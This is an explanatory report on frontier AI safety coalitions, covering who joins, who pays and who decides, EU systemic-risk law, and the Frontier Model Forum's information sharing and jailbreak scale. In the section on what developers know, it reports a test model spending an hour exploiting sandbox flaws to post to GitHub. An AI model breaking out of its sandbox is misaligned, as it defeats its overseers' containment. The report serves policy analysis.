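# Frontier AI safety coalitions: who belongs to them, what they work on and whether they address systemic risks

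## What a frontier AI safety coalition is, and two meanings of systemic risk

A frontier AI safety coalition is a standing body or joint pledge through which organisations cooperate on the safety of the most capable AI models. Its members may be the companies that build those models, governments, universities or a mix of these. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was founded in 2023. Governments and researchers have set up their own bodies. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

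Some people think frontier AI safety coalitions should have a narrow technical agenda, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or securing them against theft. Others object that this leaves out systemic risks, and still others think no coalition will work without public authority behind it. Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. "Frontier" has several definitions, and the choice among them determines who can join. "Systemic risk" has two quite different meanings, so a company and its critic can disagree about whether the company tests for it and both be right.

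### Where the frontier lies and who may join

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that people build on them. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, repairing a program and explaining a blood test. The boundary of the category is vague. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, without specifying how well they must perform them, and notes that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

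The Frontier Model Forum admits members by capability, so it needs a precise definition of a frontier model. For membership purposes, its *Our mission* defines one as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison may use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

For example, if a firm applies on 1 December 2026, its best model has to beat the models that have been in wide use since 1 December 2025 or earlier. Even if a much better rival came out in February 2026, the firm's model can still qualify. But if the firm waits until March 2027 to apply with the same model, the rival will have been out for more than twelve months, and the firm's model will no longer qualify. The standard therefore trails the best models by a year. The Forum chose this looser standard to include more contributors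 than just the makers of the newest models.

An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum need not have built such a model. The Forum's *Membership* and *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) both require evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. A company that mainly runs other firms' models for its customers could therefore in principle join. Applicants must also show a record of safety work and promise financial support for at least three years. Capable firms can also stay out. In July 2026, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

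The planners of the Standards Authority have not yet set the threshold that would determine whose models need assessment. The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article that relays reporting by the US technology site The Information. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round. They could come under the standards later if their models reached a threshold written by the Authority. Some people in the industry already worry that this would give the founders a barrier against competitors, especially developers of open models who have no part in drafting the rules.

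Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body in July 2026. His version would cover every frontier-class model, open or closed and from any country, but would exempt start-ups and academic systems. TechCentral quotes him as expecting the frontier label to attract companies because it is "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". It may, but a developer that dislikes being tested might also argue that its model falls short of the frontier.

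### Five forms of coalition

Coalitions take at least five forms, which differ mainly in what the body can do to or for its participants.

An industry association pools the knowledge and money of competing companies. In the Frontier Model Forum, for example, member firms fund work on best practices, research and information sharing. A government-led research fund pays outside scientists to work on problems it chooses, as the UK-led Alignment Project does for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. A mixed expert programme brings together people from companies, universities and public bodies to produce shared analysis or guidance. One example is the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China.

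A self-regulatory organisation is run by the industry but has more power over its members, because it sets rules for them and may inspect or punish them. The planned Standards Authority would be an example. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded body that polices US brokers under government oversight. The companies turned to this plan after seeking federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). According to 李, the body is meant to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and create a system for accrediting auditors. Whether it would test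 models itself was still under discussion in late September.

A joint pledge does not need an organisation. Several parties sign the same list of commitments, and each carries out its own share. One example is the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026.

### Systemic risk in EU law

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives "systemic risk" a legal definition. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, it comes down to three conditions:

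- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The impact can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the developer through the firms that build on its model to their customers.

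The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition.

The condition about capabilities narrows the definition most. If a model well behind the frontier could cause a harm just as easily, that harm is not a systemic risk in the legal sense, however many people suffer it. Systemic risk also differs from the Act's better-known "high-risk" category, which depends on how a system is used. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that evaluates job candidates. The software is high-risk because of what an employer uses it for, while the general-purpose model underneath may pose systemic risk because of what it can do.

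Capability is hard to measure, so the Act also sets a threshold for training compute. As Kierans and colleagues explain, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). This definition, too, determines which developers the rules cover. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for such models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

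Those rules form one chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. It works much like a joint pledge, except that signatories would have the underlying legal duties even if they hadn't signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

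Signatories with the most advanced models must always assess four risks, which the chapter's text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls "specified systemic risks":

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, for instance because a model makes it much easier for a malicious person to design or obtain a weapon.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
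- Cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks that a model makes possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

Signatories must also list other possible risks under five headings (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and work out which of them are systemic. The drafters' examples are broad and include economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. A provider then analyses each risk it has identified and decides whether the level is acceptable. If it is not, the provider adds safeguards and starts again. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, also describes this cycle in its summary of the chapter.

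Still, the four specified risks are subject to stricter rules than the rest. For each of them, a provider must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For any other risk, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Whether another risk is listed at all also depends a good deal on the provider's judgement.

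### Systemic risk from interaction

The second meaning is closer to how the term is used in banking. The risk arises from the ways many AI systems, firms and institutions depend on and affect one another, and inspecting a single model may not reveal it.

Suppose ten payment companies each use an AI model to approve transactions, and each model fails on one day in a thousand. If the companies use ten different models that fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is (1/1000)^10, or one in 10^30. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in a thousand, or about once every three years. Each company fails equally often in both cases, but with a shared model they all fail on the same day, so a shop whose payment company is down cannot switch to another.

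The model in this example is no worse than the others and need not be especially capable. The fault could be as ordinary as a botched update.

A bioweapons evaluation might include an uplift study, in which one group of people attempts tasks related to making a pathogen with the model's help and another group attempts them without it. If the first group does much better, the developer can train the model to refuse such requests, filter its answers and run the study again. This directly addresses a systemic risk in the legal sense, the first on the Code's list. But the study's result doesn't depend on how many firms rely on the model, and a model that refuses every question about pathogens can still go down and take all ten payment companies down with it. A second supplier, or a way of working without the model for a day, would help those companies but wouldn't make a bioweapon harder to build.

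The two senses overlap in the official texts. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the explanatory preamble to the Act, includes the effects of interaction among the risks that deserve attention, along with the chance that one event sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes interactions with other AI systems, collusion or conflict between them, and the number of businesses that use a model. A signatory that took these lines seriously could well study shared dependence.

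It would face two obstacles, however. The drafters treat interaction as a source of risk to consider, not as one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The risk must also still meet the legal definition, which requires it to be specific to frontier capabilities. The payment failure plainly spreads across the value chain and could easily be large enough to matter to the EU market, but it is doubtful that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. One could argue that the companies all chose the same model because only a frontier model was good enough for the job, which would tie the outage to its capabilities. That argument fails if an older model would have served them equally well.

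A further problem is that each provider assesses the risks that stem from its own model. It can count its own customers, but it may not know which of them have a backup from a competitor, or whether that competitor rents space in the same data centre.

### Outputs and outcomes

A coalition's outputs are what it produces, such as reports, grants, standards, tools and warnings. Its outcomes are the changes it causes, either in what developers do or in how much harm takes place. The Frontier Model Forum has four workstreams, which cover biology, cyber threats, security and the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. A paper from the biology workstream on how to test a model would be an output. If a member then ran the test, found a problem and held back a release it would otherwise have made, that would be an outcome.

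Outputs are easy to count because coalitions publish them, but outcomes are harder to establish, mainly because one has to show that the coalition caused them. That requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. For example, the Forum requires every member to show that it has safety review processes that may lead it to delay or suspend a model. If a member did delay a model, the Forum could claim an outcome only if the company would otherwise have gone ahead, and a company careful enough to meet the criterion might well have delayed regardless. Harm is even harder to use as evidence, at least for rare catastrophes. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack is what one would expect if the Forum's work had prevented one, but also if nobody had attempted one.

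## Who belongs, who pays and who decides

Companies, academics and governments all take part in frontier AI safety coalitions, but seldom on equal terms. A company may sit on the board that sets the budget, while a professor receives a grant and an official attends a workshop. The main standing bodies are the Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum, the Alignment Project, the Open Secure AI Alliance and the World Internet Conference's AI safety programme. None is known to give all three groups a vote. Pledges such as the White House Accord and the Paris Call have signatories instead of members, so the question of who votes applies less directly to them.

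### The Partnership on AI, an earlier model

Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. It is a US non-profit that develops good practice for AI in general, including its use in editing news images, hiring and medicine. Apple joined in January 2017, and Baidu became the first Chinese member in October 2018. By 2024 the Partnership had 126 partner organisations in 16 countries, including companies, universities and campaign groups. Corporate contributions and philanthropic grants fund its work.

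Of the five bodies, the Partnership shares power most widely. In December 2025, nine of its 17 directors came from outside the corporate world. They included professors at Brown University and the University of Pretoria, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union and representatives of the Ford Foundation and the BBC. Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each had a director, but no government did. If every director has one vote, the companies cannot outvote the other directors.

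Membership in the Partnership did not guarantee influence. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020. It complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that the Partnership had not changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, which the Partnership did not support. The Partnership can publish guidance but cannot make its partners follow it, and giving campaigners more votes would not change that.

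The Partnership still covers a wide field. It published guidance on safely deploying large general-purpose models in 2023, and its database of AI incidents moved to an independent non-profit in 2022. But when four leading developers wanted a body for the most capable models, they set up a new one with a narrower membership. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they praised the Partnership's contributions and promised to explore ways to support it.

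### The Frontier Model Forum

Those four developers were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2023 they opened the Forum to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, which they defined as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Under a literal reading, only a developer whose model had just surpassed all others could have joined. The current rule is much easier to meet because it compares a model with those that have been in wide use for at least a year.

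Still, few companies have joined. The Frontier Model Forum admitted Amazon and Meta in May 2024, and the news list in its *Publications* shows no new member since. The Forum says its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but in August 2026 its home page listed only the four founders. The Forum has not announced that Amazon or Meta has left, so the home page may simply be incomplete.

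The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and chambers of commerce, while charities come under section 501(c)(3). A trade association serves the common interests of its members, and US law allows it to lobby for them. The Forum states that it provides public benefits and does not lobby. It does answer government consultations, and in June 2026 it gave testimony for a House subcommittee hearing on AI security.

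Executive director Chris Meserole leads the Frontier Model Forum, and a board of company representatives oversees it. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names six directors, one from each member. Four have job titles in policy or public affairs, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. None has the title of safety researcher, though the companies' researchers may well shape the Forum's technical papers.

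The Forum's members fund it through fees that are small for companies of their size. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members paid equal fees and the Forum had no other income, each would have paid $500,000 in 2025. Programmes accounted for between 55% and 61% of spending in the two years, and administration for most of the rest.

In 2023 the founders also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum mentions no such board in its annual report or current description of its governance. The founders said they would consult governments and civil society on the Forum's design, but neither group has a seat on the Forum's board.

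Academics and other outsiders take part mainly by attending meetings or receiving grants. The meetings include regular working groups on biosafety, where they help work out which tests and safeguards the Forum should recommend. The grants come from the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that began in late 2023. Its donors include the Forum's four founders, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the philanthropies Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation.

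The AI Safety Fund has since come under the direct control of the Forum, an association run by AI companies. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, managed the fund at first, and the first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. In June 2025 the Institute announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. The Forum itself awarded the second round in November 2025, giving more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Part of the money came from philanthropists, and some of the grants fund research into how dangerous the companies' products are. The Forum may choose its grantees well, and the annual report gives no sign of interference. But the report does not explain how the Forum chooses them, and the Institute no longer stands between the companies and the researchers.

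Governments have even less of a role. The Forum's mandate includes sharing information with them, but only member firms signed its March 2025 agreement on sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would begin without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The three companies planning it already belong to the Forum.

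### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, runs the Alignment Project, which it set up in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project is a grant programme rather than a separate association, and its coalition consists of the organisations that provide money or other support.

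The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 funders. Five are public bodies: the Institute, two other British research funders, and the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia. Four are companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rest are mainly philanthropies and investors, such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. Google and Meta are not funders, though a Google DeepMind scientist advises the project.

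The fund started with just over £15 million. In February 2026 new partners brought it to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million (about $7.5 million), a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. The announcement does not break down the other £21 million or so by government, company and philanthropic funding, so it is hard to judge how much the project depends on the industry.

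The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes how the first round worked. Applicants sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve and how they would solve it. The Institute judged these on five criteria:

- relevance to the project's research priorities
- feasibility within the time and budget
- innovation beyond small improvements to existing work
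- usefulness to policymakers, companies or other researchers
- the ability of the team to deliver

Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by the Institute. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full applications. This independence matters because sponsors may want the proposals they helped improve to succeed.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the £27 million total averages £450,000 per project.

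OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects that can receive money. The timing supports this, because applications closed in September 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant after expert reviewers had already assessed the proposals. But the guidance allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, and final decisions take those reviews into account. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were funders from the start, so they could have reviewed applications in this way, but it is not public whether they did.

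The funding may not be pooled, either. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that the Institute funds directly, but 6 to 24 months for the programme in general. This suggests that particular funders back particular projects. If so, a company could decline to pay for research it disliked but could not stop another funder from supporting it. This power would be weaker than a veto, but it could still matter if most of the money came from companies.

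Academics have more influence here than in the Frontier Model Forum. The project has seven expert advisers, who guide its direction and research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Five are professors, including Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Shafi Goldwasser of the University of California, Berkeley. The other two are the Google DeepMind scientist and the head of Redwood Research, a non-profit. The selection guidance gives the advisers no role in scoring applications.

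Advisers and applicants come from the same small field, which creates a possible conflict of interest. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is among the 60 grantees. This is not evidence that the panel favoured it, and excluding every organisation with a link to an adviser would rule out some of the best-known researchers. But the Institute does not name the panel's members in its guidance or its announcement of the awards, so outsiders cannot check how closely they are linked to the grantees.

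The Alignment Project also shows how little a coalition of funders commits to. In February 2026 the Department said a second round would open that summer. By August the Institute had closed applications and said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A grant programme can end after one round, while its grantees are still doing their research, whereas Forum members must promise support for at least three years.

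### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The chip maker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Alliance develops and shares open tools for protecting software and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 120 organisations as inaugural partners. Most are not frontier developers. They include security firms such as CrowdStrike, chip makers such as Intel, and businesses that mainly use AI, such as Uber and Visa. The partners that build large models include Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. A few non-profits also belong, including Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI. The list includes no universities or government bodies.

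Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are absent from the Alliance, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained its absence by citing his worry that people could turn open-weight models into weapons, and he argued for mandatory safety tests of all models, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. The absence of the other three is harder to explain because they have all released open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google reportedly signed the open letter that led to the Alliance.

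When a journalist asked why OpenAI was not a member, Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, replied that several big companies had not signed up and that hundreds of others were waiting for approval. This did not explain OpenAI's absence, since he did not say that OpenAI had applied. The long queue shows that the Alliance is popular, but a hundred more software companies would not make up for the missing developers if the aim were to agree on how to build the most capable models.

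NVIDIA's commercial position was another difficulty. It sells the chips on which many organisations run open models, so it stands to gain if more organisations run these models themselves. A competitor might hesitate to contribute to a project that NVIDIA controlled. On 2 September 2026, five weeks after the launch, NVIDIA handed the Alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects and had been a partner in the Alliance from the start. The foundation describes itself as a home for collaboration on software, hardware, standards and data (Linux Foundation, 2026).

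The Linux Foundation now controls who joins by vetting applicants, but it is less clear who decides what the members work on. NVIDIA's founding statement describes no board, voting rule, membership fee or budget, but it does describe contributions in kind. For example, Microsoft brings a system that uses several AI agents to find software flaws, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise contributes to a method for checking the identity of agents. In open-source projects, the people who write and maintain the code often have more say than those who only join, and the same may be true here.

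Academics and governments could take part in the Alliance through one of its projects, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under this proposal, organisations would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence so that others could learn from them. Proposed members include independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and government and standards organisations, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). An official who joined SAFE would see reports that the public does not, which could be more useful than a seat on a board. But SAFE members would not necessarily have a vote in the Alliance.

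### The World Internet Conference programme

Two academics co-lead the World Internet Conference's AI safety programme: Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge. The programme is part of the Conference's Specialized Committee on AI and plans an annual series of reports. The first is the Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

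The list of experts and contributors includes more than 50 organisations. Among the companies are Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, MiniMax and China's three big telecoms operators. The universities include Peking, Tsinghua, Southampton, Münster and the Technical University of Munich. The public bodies include the China Internet Network Information Center, Sri Lanka's computer emergency response team and a regional office of UNESCO. All three groups therefore take part, and they come from a wider range of countries than the members of the Frontier Model Forum or the Alliance.

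But taking part may mean very little. The list includes members of the Conference, invited experts and people who only supplied material or comments, so a government agency that corrected a paragraph would appear the same way as a company that worked on the report for months. No American developer of frontier models is listed, and neither are DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of China's best-known developers of open-weight models.

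The writing group has the most control over the text. Its 11 members all come from Chinese research institutions or the Conference itself. Zeng is one of them, but his British co-lead is not. The report describes its conclusions as the writing group's scholarly assessments, which "do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country". This disclaimer makes it easier for public bodies to contribute, because an official can help with a chapter without ministry approval. It also means that Baidu and UNESCO accepted no obligation by being listed.

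The report's front matter names no funder. That would be a serious omission for a grant programme, because whoever pays can decide which research happens. This report was written largely by people with salaries from universities and institutes, so the bigger question is who has the final say over its wording. The published list of writers is only part of the answer, because it does not show whether the Conference or its committee had to approve the text.

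### Overlapping memberships

Several companies belong to or support more than one coalition, so counting coalitions exaggerates how many separate companies have decided to cooperate. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance, help to fund the Alignment Project and have employees on the board of the Partnership on AI. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, sat on the boards of both the Forum and the Partnership in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Forum and support the Alignment Project. Google and Meta belong to the Forum but neither fund the Alignment Project nor belong to the Alliance.

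There is much less overlap between the American and Chinese developers. No member of the Forum appears among the contributors to the World Internet Conference report. Lenovo and Nokia, the latter through its Shanghai subsidiary, are on both that list and the Alliance's, but neither makes frontier models. If a safety problem required an agreement between the leading American and Chinese developers, none of the five bodies would currently bring them together.

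The table compares the five bodies' formal arrangements, with the latest published figures.

| Body | Legal form | Who belongs | Who pays | Who decides | Role of academics | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | US non-profit | 126 organisations from industry, universities and civil society | Companies and philanthropies | Board of 17, with nine directors from outside companies | Two professors on the board | No board seat |
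| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | US 501(c)(6) non-profit | Six AI companies | Member fees; revenue of $3 million in 2025 | Board of company representatives | Receive grants and attend expert meetings | Share information; no board seat |
| Alignment Project (2025) | Grant programme of a UK government institute | 16 funders and supporters | Governments, companies and philanthropies; £27 million in total | The Institute, with an independent panel; funders may also score applications | Advise and receive grants | UK runs it; Canada and Australia support it |
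| Open Secure AI Alliance (2026) | Linux Foundation project | More than 120 organisations, mostly companies | No published budget in the founding statement; members contribute tools | Linux Foundation vets members; founding statement gives no voting rules | No university listed; researchers could join SAFE | No government listed; public bodies could join SAFE |
| World Internet Conference programme | Programme of an international organisation's AI committee | Contributors from more than 50 organisations | No funder named in the report's front matter | Writing group of 11 drafts the report | Lead the programme and write much of the report | Public bodies contribute but are not bound |

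## The case for a narrow technical agenda

Supporters of a narrow technical agenda want safety coalitions to focus on a few severe dangers, such as AI models that help people make biological weapons, and on practical ways to detect and reduce them. They argue that competing companies are well placed to do this work together but would struggle to cooperate on much else. Supporters can hold this view and still think other harms are important.

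### What developers know and can test for

Developers can do things to their own models that nobody else can. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists seven safety tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. They include checking training data for security flaws, watching for illicit requests, and making the model resist jailbreaks (inputs that get it to ignore its safeguards). A university researcher might invent a better method for any of these tasks, but could not apply it to a closed model without the developer's help.

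Developers also tend to learn about new dangers first. Meserole (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, told Congress that more powerful models would require trusted channels for the industry to inform the public and policymakers about capabilities and risks. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI. The company was testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocked access to the wider internet. The model's instructions included posting a result on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and it spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in the sandbox until it could do so. OpenAI paused deployment of the model and built new safeguards.

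Nobody without access to the model could have found this. But OpenAI also said that its existing evaluations had not captured the risks of such long-running tasks. Developers can only test for dangers that someone has thought of, and they can overlook dangers even with access to the model.

Severe misuse is easier to test for than most harms. A tester can specify a dangerous task, see how far the model gets and repeat the test on the next version. The Frontier Model Forum calls such procedures frontier capability assessments. They test whether a model could increase risks to public safety, for instance by helping someone develop CBRN weapons. It would be much harder to test before release whether a model will concentrate economic power, because that depends on who buys it, what competitors do and how governments respond.

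Early warning is another reason to focus on the frontier. Ball expected any costly AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If he is right, tests of the most advanced models show what many more people will soon be able to do and give governments some time to prepare.

### What rivals can agree on

Competing companies cooperate more easily when they define a problem the same way. In November 2026 the Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Many companies already have their own scales, so one firm may rate a jailbreak "serious" when another rates it "moderate".

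The draft gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. They measure how much an attacker gains compared with existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak allows, how easy it is to find and how easy it is to use. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic may score zero for capability gain, since criminals can already buy that service. A jailbreak scores three for capability gain if it makes the model about as useful to the attacker as one with no safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

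The rivals could work on this together because each needs to decide which flaws to fix first, and none has to give up a product or a customer. The scale is less useful as a measure of total danger, because the same jailbreak will get a lower score as ordinary hacking tools improve, even if it does as much damage.

### How the Forum's information-sharing agreement works

The Forum's main mechanism for cooperation is the agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025. It took about a year of work with the firms' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and to set up legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories of information:

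- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who may be behind them and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

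Suppose a researcher at one member firm discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. The published terms suggest a process like this:

1. The firm checks that the finding belongs to one of the three categories. A rival's launch date or a forecast of demand does not.
2. The firm decides whether to share it. The agreement is voluntary.
3. If it does share, the finding goes confidentially to the other member firms, and ideally to the teams that build defences against that kind of attack.
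4. Those teams may use it only for permitted purposes. They could, for example, add the jailbreak to their own tests or generate training examples that teach their model to refuse it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted purposes for shared information: threat detection, safe model development, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, safety guidance, monitoring systems and vulnerability assessments. All must serve safety or security. A firm that learned about a rival's new capability could therefore test its own model for it, but not use the information to build a competing product.

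That distinction may be hard to draw. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. The Forum's announcement and later updates do not explain how it checks what recipients do with the information. They also describe no penalty for a firm that misuses a finding or withholds a serious one.

The Forum defends its narrow scope on practical grounds. If firms shared everything about AI risk, the people who fix jailbreaks would have to search through unrelated material. Firms would also share less if they feared lawsuits, regulators or the loss of trade secrets. With a short list of topics, the Forum can bring together the teams that work on the same technical problem.

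It also separates information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and can include near misses and early suspicions. An incident report usually goes to a public authority after a specific event, often because the law requires it. The Forum warns that firms would share less if taking part exposed them to reporting duties. That is plausible, but it also suits the firms, because a government outside the channel may learn of a danger after the companies' competitors do.

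Members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum has also used it to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The document gives no figures for how much firms have shared. The Forum's next step is a pilot with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and it is exploring ways to include governments.

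### How much sharing can help

A simple calculation shows why six competitors might want such an agreement. Suppose each firm has a 30% chance of spotting a particular threat, independently of the others. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7^6, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one spots it is about 88%.

Without sharing, the 88% chance that at least one firm spots the threat is of little help to most of them. Each firm has only a 30% chance of knowing about it, and the chance that all six spot it independently is 0.3^6, which is less than one in a thousand. If any firm that spots the threat always tells the rest, all six know about it 88% of the time.

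Firms may not always tell the rest, since the agreement is voluntary. If each shares only half of what it finds, any one competitor has a 0.15 chance of both spotting the threat and passing it on. A given firm remains unaware only if it misses the threat itself and hears nothing from the other five, so its chance of knowing is 1 − 0.7 × 0.85^5, or about 69%. That is much lower than the 88% with full sharing, but more than twice the firm's chance alone.

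The assumption that the firms succeed or fail independently is harder to defend. They train similar models on similar data, hire from the same small field and read the same research, so they may overlook the same things. Suppose half of all threats exploit a blind spot that all six firms share, so no firm spots them, and each firm has an independent 0.6 chance of spotting any other threat. Each firm's overall chance is still 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. But the chance that at least one of the six spots a threat falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^6), or just under 50%.

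The choice of new participants then matters a great deal. A seventh firm with the same blind spot would raise the figure by about a tenth of a percentage point. A seventh participant that also spotted only 30% of threats, but whose successes were statistically independent of the other firms', would raise it to about 65%. The Forum's planned pilot with other frontier developers will help most if those developers work differently from its members. Academics, security firms or developers from other countries might add more than another company like the first six, even if they know less about frontier models.

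### The competition-law obstacle

US competition law, usually called antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A safety agreement can look like one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines four ways in which cooperation could cause trouble:

- Restricting output. If developers agreed to pause work on models that crossed a danger threshold, customers would get fewer or later products.
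- Fixing prices. Firms that jointly decided how to recover the cost of safety testing could end up agreeing on what to charge.
- Dividing markets. One developer might promise to stay out of biology if another stayed out of cybersecurity.
- Sharing commercially sensitive information. A warning about an unreleased model's abilities could also tell rivals what the company is about to launch.

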